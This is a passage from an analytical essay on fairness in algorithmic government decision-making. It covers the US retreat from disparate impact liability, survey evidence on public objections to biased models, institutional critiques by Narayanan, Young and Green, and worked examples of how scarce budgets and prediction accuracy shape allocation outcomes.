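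They also think models can improve accountability. An official may give reasons that had little to do with her decision, and nobody can inspect her mind to check. A program's objective function is what it actually optimised, and critics can propose a different one and test its effects. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can usually satisfy its duty to give reasons by explaining the model's purpose, how it works in general and how well it performed in tests.

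The argument assumes that people with legal authority set the objective, as Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge. The ruling on the humanities grants illustrates this limit, since using a model did not give DOGE a power that Congress had withheld. But even an authorised objective leaves many choices open. Officials who want to help the sickest patients may not have said whether the model should predict costs or illnesses, and those who want welfare claims screened without bias may not have chosen a fairness measure.

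Coglianese and Lehr could answer that an objective is not fully stated until officials have made these choices too. That is a good answer where officials make the choices, publish them and can reverse them, but it does not cover a department that approves the aim and leaves the rest to its contractor. Two models can also score equally well on a complete objective while flagging different people, and the objective gives no reason to prefer either model.

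American courts widen this gap by allowing broad delegations of power to agencies. A statute can constitutionally require an agency to act in the public interest without specifying whether missing a case of fraud is worse than making a needless check. The agency may lawfully choose, but someone who accepts the democratic objection will want evidence that its leaders actually made the choice and that the public could object.

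### An elected president changes the standard

In American discrimination law, political authorities have used their power over a fairness standard. Disparate impact liability lets a court find a policy discriminatory because of its effects on a group, without proof that anyone intended them. The Supreme Court first recognised it in 1971 and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New executive order takes aim at disparate impact discrimination claims* (2025). An employer could defend such a policy by showing that it served a legitimate business purpose, but could still lose if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

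Disparate impact doctrine is especially important for models, because developers usually leave race out and a program has no intentions. Suppose a state agency with federal funding audited Black taxpayers at three times the rate of others, roughly what Elzayn and colleagues estimate for the IRS. Under a disparate impact rule, the agency might have to justify focusing on overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. If the law prohibited only intentional discrimination, a taxpayer would need evidence that someone wanted the racial gap.

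In April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". His order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), describes equality before the law as a guarantee of "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". He argued that the threat of lawsuits pushes organisations to balance their results by race, and so to discriminate. On this reasoning, it would be suspect for an American agency to reweight by race, as Amsterdam did by nationality.

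The president told agencies to give enforcement a low priority and to start repealing their rules. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. It argued that Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination in Title VI. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations, so only the government could enforce them, and an agency that repeals its rule can no longer do so.

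Other agencies followed. The consumer finance bureau ended disparate impact liability under the main law against discrimination in lending. In May 2026, fair housing groups and two firms, including the model bias tester SolasAI, sued over the change, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The Department of Transportation amended its Title VI rules, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* describes a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission. The Education Department dropped the standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit.

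In housing, the standard has shifted with each change of president. NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, reports that the first Trump administration replaced the 2013 regulations but could not put its version into effect, and the Biden administration restored the originals. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed removing them and leaving the standard to the courts (HUD, 2026). A developer who built a tenant-screening model to satisfy the 2013 standard would have had to reconsider it repeatedly, even if nothing about the tenants had changed.

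The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule described in Amsterdam's handbook. Justice Department lawyers had called the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. In their view, unequal effects should count only when they reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

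President Trump's executive order on disparate impact liability cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court. Private individuals can still bring disparate impact claims where the law allows them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump signs executive order regarding disparate impact liability*. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, according to Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. The order told the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws, however. An employer who uses the same hiring model in several states may therefore face different standards.

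The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a related case (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say that the district designed its admissions policy for four selective schools to disadvantage Asian American pupils. Lower courts dismissed the case because these pupils still had a larger share of places than of applications. The parents want courts to consider other evidence too. If a group makes up 30% of applicants and a new policy cuts its share of places from 45% to 35%, the group does well compared with the applicant pool but badly compared with the old policy. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, which will affect how much the choice of comparison matters.

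European Union law has kept its prohibition of indirect discrimination:

| | American executive branch, on employment | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Can unequal effects be unlawful without proof of intent? | Only if they suggest that intent is likely | Yes |
| What justifies them? | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose | The rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim |
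| Who can change the standard? | The president can change federal enforcement, but only Congress or the courts can change the law | All member governments acting together, with the European Parliament's consent |

The European standard is harder for a single new government to change, which protects minorities but also makes it harder for voters to correct. Neither system lets developers choose the standard, but they still have some discretion because neither system prescribes a fairness measure.

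The American changes also complicate the democratic objection. Voters elected the president, but they had also elected the Congress that adopted disparate impact for employment. Thompson Coburn's *DOJ drops disparate impact liability from Title VI* explains that the Justice Department issued its rule without inviting public comment, under an exception for matters such as grants. The Education Department also skipped public comment. Someone who agrees with Citron that programmers should not make rules without public comment has a reason to object when officials do so, even if officials have more authority than programmers.

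### What the public objects to

In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson tested how Americans react to problems with a government model. In June 2019 they recruited 1,460 adults online and gave each a short description of a model that predicted either a child's risk of abuse or a defendant's risk of missing trial. Some descriptions mentioned no problem, while others said that the model was biased, that officials could not see how it worked, or that it reduced human contact. Participants rated the government's use of the model on scales from −10 to 10. The table shows how much each problem lowered the average rating, after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

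| Problem | Feelings about its use | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

Bias had the largest effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Conservatives viewed the models more favourably than liberals did, but both groups reacted most strongly to bias, then to the lack of transparency. Schiff and colleagues found no reliable difference between the child welfare and court examples, although they had expected people to be more protective of children. The sample probably overrepresented young people, and attitudes may have changed as AI has become more familiar.

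The agreement between liberals and conservatives is real but limited, because participants were told that a model was biased and did not have to decide what counts as bias. President Trump and the groups that oppose his order could all give a biased model a low rating and still disagree about whether an unintended racial gap makes a model biased. In Rawls's terms, the experiment measured people's support for a concept of fairness, but not which conception of it they hold.

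### When majorities choose unfair standards

A public vote could choose an unjust conception of fairness. Suppose four-fifths of a city's voters approve a threshold under which most needless investigations fall on the remaining fifth. The minority would have an obvious complaint even though every vote counted equally.

Christiano answers that democratic authority has limits, which follow from its justification. If people should obey majorities because voting publicly treats them as equals, they no longer have that reason to obey a majority that takes away a minority's vote or basic liberties. He also worries about minorities that lose almost every vote. A badly chosen threshold usually won't cross these limits, so on his view it may be binding even though it is unfair, and the people it burdens can campaign to change it.

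People will also disagree about whether a majority has gone too far. Many would give that question to judges, as happened when a court struck down the cancellation of the humanities grants. Waldron objects that judges disagree about rights as much as other citizens do, and that they also decide by majority vote, but among far fewer people. John Hart Ely defended a limited role for courts in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should intervene mainly where the political process shuts people out or works systematically against a minority, because elections are least likely to correct those faults.

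Ely's argument is relevant to welfare models because some of the people affected, including many of the non-UK nationals whom DWP's model flags, cannot vote in British general elections. The all-affected principle would give them a say in the fairness measure, but elections do not. A department could consult them directly or let them challenge the measure in court. It could also build a limit on the error rate for this group into the model, but its members would have no more control over whoever chose that limit than over Parliament.

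## Whether fairness belongs to the model or to the institution

If a department capped its model's error rate for non-UK nationals, that would not change the rules on who may claim, the time staff take over a flagged request or the chances of winning an appeal. Some critics conclude that fairness is a property of the whole institution, not of the model.

### COMPAS without a racial gap

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had examined COMPAS and found no racial disparity. Courts would still use the scores to jail people before trial for crimes they might commit later. Defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Communities that already have many people in jail would still bear more of the wider harm that jailing causes, and the tool might still delay deeper reform. Narayanan argues that equal error rates would not answer any of these objections,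 yet the debate about COMPAS was mostly about the racial gap. He does not argue that the objections succeed.

Narayanan sees the same problem in hiring. Vendors of software that screens job applicants advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product can predict how well someone will do the job. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, one tool scored it much higher. A program that scored applicants at random would satisfy statistical parity and have equal false positive rates, but a rejected applicant would still have good reason to complain. Narayanan calls efforts to make hiring software fair "a bandage for a bandage" because he suspects that employers use it to avoid admitting that their hiring methods don't work.

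### In what sense a program can be unfair

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the idea of a category mistake in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building. Narayanan thinks asking whether an algorithm can be fair involves a similar confusion. The question could be about the model's statistics, which reveal little about what happens to people, or about how people are faring under the system, which nobody can determine by examining the model alone.

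Another argument for this view starts from responsibility. Strictly speaking, treating someone unfairly is an act for which whoever does it can be held responsible, and a model cannot be held responsible for anything. People can still call a model unfair in a derived sense, as in Aristotle's example of calling food healthy because it helps make an animal healthy. A biased score can contribute to unfair treatment by officials or be a sign of past unfair treatment. Calling the model unfair is then a harmless shorthand, as long as nobody uses it to excuse the people who built or adopted the model.

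Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible for what it does if it can form aims, act on them and respond to reasons. If they are right, a welfare office, unlike its risk score, can be unfair in something close to the strict sense even though it has no mind of its own.

### Why harm persists

Narayanan looks back on a decade of work on algorithmic fairness and finds few cases in which treating the problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. One of the three causes he gives is that a statistical disparity is often a symptom of an institution that works badly, such as the criminal justice system. In those cases, only reforming the institution would help.

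In other cases, people have no way to get an explanation or to appeal. Agencies resist providing one because they would have to pay staff to run it, and automation was supposed to save that money. He and a colleague found that vendors repeatedly promised full automation and then, when errors appeared, pointed to fine print requiring that a human always make the final decision.

The remaining cause is political disagreement. In 2016 journalists found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the choice perpetuated past injustice, but asks how far one company must make up for centuries of discrimination, and who should decide. A researcher can write a fairness measure to match almost any answer. He thinks the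 public has to settle these questions through democratic politics, and that people will fiercely resist a measure most of them reject, even if it is philosophically impressive.

### Studying the whole bureaucracy

He proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation, its staff, its software and the people it makes decisions about. The table summarises his comparison with older bureaucracies.

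| Level | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Officials work them out while making policy and rarely state them | Someone must state them |
| Policies | Rules that put people into priority categories | Trained models, coded rules or both |
| Individual decisions | Front-line staff | Staff and software together |

The top row raises the difficulty Lindblom identified, that officials may not know their goals until they compare policies. Narayanan suggests that officials set goals while analysts build and test the model, so that they can see what each goal would mean in practice.

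An audit of a model alone can miss disparities that come from how people use it. Narayanan cites Stevenson's finding that risk scores in Kentucky's bail reform benefited white defendants more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient after the change than judges in racially mixed urban areas, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, releases of Black and white defendants rose by similar amounts. A developer could not have found this gap in the score's error rates.

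### The basic structure and structural injustice

The idea that justice belongs to institutions has older roots. Rawls called a society's main institutions its basic structure and the primary subject of justice, because they begin to shape people's lives before people have made any choices. He meant his principles for these institutions and warned that such principles might not suit smaller bodies.

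Iris Marion Young described how injustice can arise without a wrongdoer. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Flats near her job are too expensive, so she spends her savings on a car to be able to live further out. She finds a flat she can afford, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has. Everyone she deals with follows the rules, and many are kind to her. Young calls her position a structural injustice, because many people's normal, accepted behaviour has left a whole class of people vulnerable to losing their homes.

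Even if the landlord used a tenant-screening model with equal error rates for every group, Sandy would still be unable to pay the deposit. Young did not blame the landlord or the developer for the injustice. She argued that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. Critics worry that nobody may act on a responsibility shared so widely.

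### Closing a gap without asking why it exists

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) connects fairness measures with a dispute over method in political philosophy. Ideal theorists start by describing a perfectly just world and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual injustice and look for its causes. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on algorithmic fairness as small-scale ideal theory. Researchers imagine a world where some statistic is equal across groups, measure the distance from it, and adjust the model to reduce that distance.

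They see three weaknesses in this approach. First, it can overlook or misdescribe an injustice that the ideal leaves out. For instance, a judge who refuses parole to everyone treats all groups equally but ignores what each prisoner is due. Second, closing a gap may not address its cause, or may make matters worse. Third, an ideal world where everyone does their duty gives little guidance about what one person should do when others do not.

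Suppose a benefits office refuses 30% of claims from one district and 15% from another. The model may be misreading the first district's records, in which case its developers should correct it. Or the district's advice centre may have closed, so people send in incomplete forms, in which case the government should reopen it. Or local employers may be misreporting wages, which inspectors should investigate. Lowering the approval threshold for that district would close the gap in all three cases, but it would not fix the cause in the last two.

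Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wants reformers to identify what causes a problem before deciding what to do and "who should be charged with correcting it". She still uses ideals, but as hypotheses about what might solve the problem, which people should revise if they fail. But a claimant who needs money this month cannot wait for a full explanation. Lowering the threshold could be reasonable in the meantime, even if it would be a poor permanent policy.

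### Green's way round the conflict between measures

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable only because people study a single decision in isolation. He calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness. Substantive algorithmic fairness also considers where the differences between groups came from and what the decision does to people.

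Green considers a perfect pretrial risk score, which would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. But he thinks discrimination has created conditions that give Black Americans a higher real risk of committing crimes, so a perfect score would send a larger share of them to jail. With the base rates of 50% and 20% in the earlier example, it would flag half of group A and a fifth of group B, and nobody could object by pointing to errors.

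Green proposes two kinds of reform. A "relational" response reduces the differences between groups before the decision, for instance through better schools and housing, or by decriminalising behaviour that the law criminalised in order to subjugate minorities. A "structural" response makes a high score less harmful. Courts could detain fewer people, or offer support to those at high risk. He reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and that reoffending did not rise.

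He applies the same reasoning to college admissions, where the usual choice is between one standard for everyone and preferences for disadvantaged applicants. Governments could make that choice matter less by making schools more equal, and make rejection less harmful by creating more routes to a comfortable life without a degree.

These reforms do not refute the theorem. Relational reforms would ease the conflict by bringing base rates closer together, while structural ones would leave the measures in conflict but lower the stakes. Relational reforms could take decades, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. Green accepts ordinary fairness tests where the differences do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one. People will often disagree about whether a case meets those conditions.

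### When the budget shrinks

A ranking model usually takes the number of places as given, although that number strongly affects how groups fare. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of sharing out scarce places. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and people in the category where places run out have equal chances of getting one. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed portion of the places.

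Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for housing. The high-need category contains 380 people from group A and 20 from group B, and everyone else is in the lower-need category. The table shows the effect of strict ranking as the budget falls.

| Places | Group A housed | Group B housed | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 69% | 51% | 18 points | 1.4 |
| 560 | 44.2% | 11.8% | 32.4 points | 3.7 |
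| 400 | 38% | 2% | 36 points | 19 |
| 200 | 19% | 1% | 18 points | 19 |
| 40 | 3.8% | 0.2% | 3.6 points | 19 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the ratio rises from 1.4 with 1,200 places to 19 with 200. An official who watched the absolute gap would see 18 points in both cases. With 40 places the gap would look small, but only because hardly anyone was getting housing.

Moon and Guha show that the ratio can become arbitrarily large when places are scarce. That requires one group to be almost absent from the top category. In this example the ratio stops rising once places fall to 400, because below that number only high-need people get housing and further cuts reduce both groups' chances by the same proportion. If the 400 high-need people included only two from group B, the ratio would reach 199.

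Reserving half the places for each category would keep the ratio at about 2 for any budget up to 800 places. But with 400 places, 200 high-need people would go without housing while 200 people with lower needs were housed. Someone who puts the worst-off first could reasonably prefer strict ranking despite its ratio of 19.

Moon and Guha used shelter data from a large North American city to simulate a policy that puts families ahead of single adults. With permanent housing for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees' chances are about 26% higher. Weighted shares of 70% for families and 30% for single adults cut that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha suggest that officials may notice the small percentage-point gap while people in the shelters notice the larger relative difference, though the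 simulation did not test perceptions.

### A better model or more places

An agency could also spend money on more places instead of a better model. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, analyses this choice with a simple formula for the average benefit per person in the population:

V = αμ + γσφ(z)

Here α is the share of people the agency can help, μ is the average benefit of helping someone, and σ is how widely the benefit varies (its standard deviation). The model's accuracy, γ, is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. The last term, φ(z), is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off for the top α of people. A lottery would achieve αμ, so the rest of the formula is what prediction adds.

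Suppose 10,000 people could use a service that has 200 places. The average benefit per person is £500, with a standard deviation of £500, and a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the benefit, so they explain 4% of the variation. Allocating the places by lottery would produce £100,000 of benefit, and using the model would produce about £148,000. Adding 100 places and still using the model would raise the total to about £218,000. To match that with the original 200 places, the model would have to explain about 24% of the variation.

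Perdomo defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from slightly wider access divided by the gain from a slightly better model. When places are scarce, the ratio is at least on the order of γ/α, so the case for adding places gets stronger as they get scarcer. The agency must then compare the ratio with the cost of each improvement. Perdomo limits the result to cases where the service mostly helps people, the agency knows the costs, and the model correctly describes who benefits. The result does not apply to fraud investigations or detention, because expanding them does not widen access to a good.

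Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, reach a similar conclusion about finding the people in most need. They trained a model on German records to predict how long jobseekers would stay unemployed, and it explained 15% of the variation. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. To find three-quarters of these long spells, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. In this range, increasing the share of jobseekers screened by ten percentage points generally found more long spells than increasing the variation explained by the same amount. Better prediction was most valuable when the existing model was almost useless or almost perfect.

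The answer varies between programmes. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, conclude that no general theory can determine which investment matters most. In one study they cite, Wisconsin schools could get much of the value of an early warning system without predicting each pupil's risk. In another, outreach to prevent evictions worked much better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

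A more accurate prediction may also be of little use in deciding whom to help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an American model that improved on earlier predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, but the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much someone gained from employment services.

### Justice within an institution

One reply to the critics is that an institution cannot wait for a just society before it allocates what it has. Jon Elster studied such decisions in *Local Justice* (1992), including who gets a kidney, a university place or a call-up for military service. Relatively independent institutions make these decisions, and the principles they use vary with the good and the setting. A hospital that gave kidneys to friends of its financial donors would act unjustly even in a country with just taxes and schools.

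Building on Elster, Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, treat fairness as a property of the model's predictions and justice as a property of the institution's rule for allocating a good. A prediction is fair if its errors do not depend systematically on people's characteristics. A rule is just if it approximates a well-justified principle, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency. When a good is scarce and indivisible, treating people equally means allocating it by lottery.

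On this view a decision can be just but unfair. Suppose a bank lends to those most likely to repay, on the principle that they deserve loans most, but its model underestimates how often women repay. The principle may be just, but the model's predictions are unfair to women. Kuppler and colleagues do not say which principle an institution should adopt. They observe that in practice institutions, politicians, candidates and the public settle the choice by bargaining.

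The division is useful, but it classifies some familiar faults in an unexpected way. Kuppler and colleagues would treat the American health model's main fault, using cost as a proxy for need, as part of the allocation rule rather than as an unfair prediction.

### Faults that belong to the model

A component can also be faulty wherever people use it. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through a fingertip, tend to overestimate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. A well-run hospital can allow for the error, but the device still needs correcting. The same is true of the bank's model in the loan example. Complaining about the whole economy would not help the women the model underestimates.

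Audits of disparities have led to such corrections. Narayanan himself lists changes to Facebook's ad-targeting system, Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener, and changes British police made to a risk tool that had raised concerns about flagging people from poorer areas. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Each organisation could repair or abandon its model without first settling a wider political dispute.

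Narayanan still considers fairness measures useful as diagnostics, which may alert people to discrimination somewhere in the system, but he opposes making them constraints that a model must satisfy. Someone who lost a benefit because of a biased score might prefer a constraint, since an agency can ignore a diagnosis.
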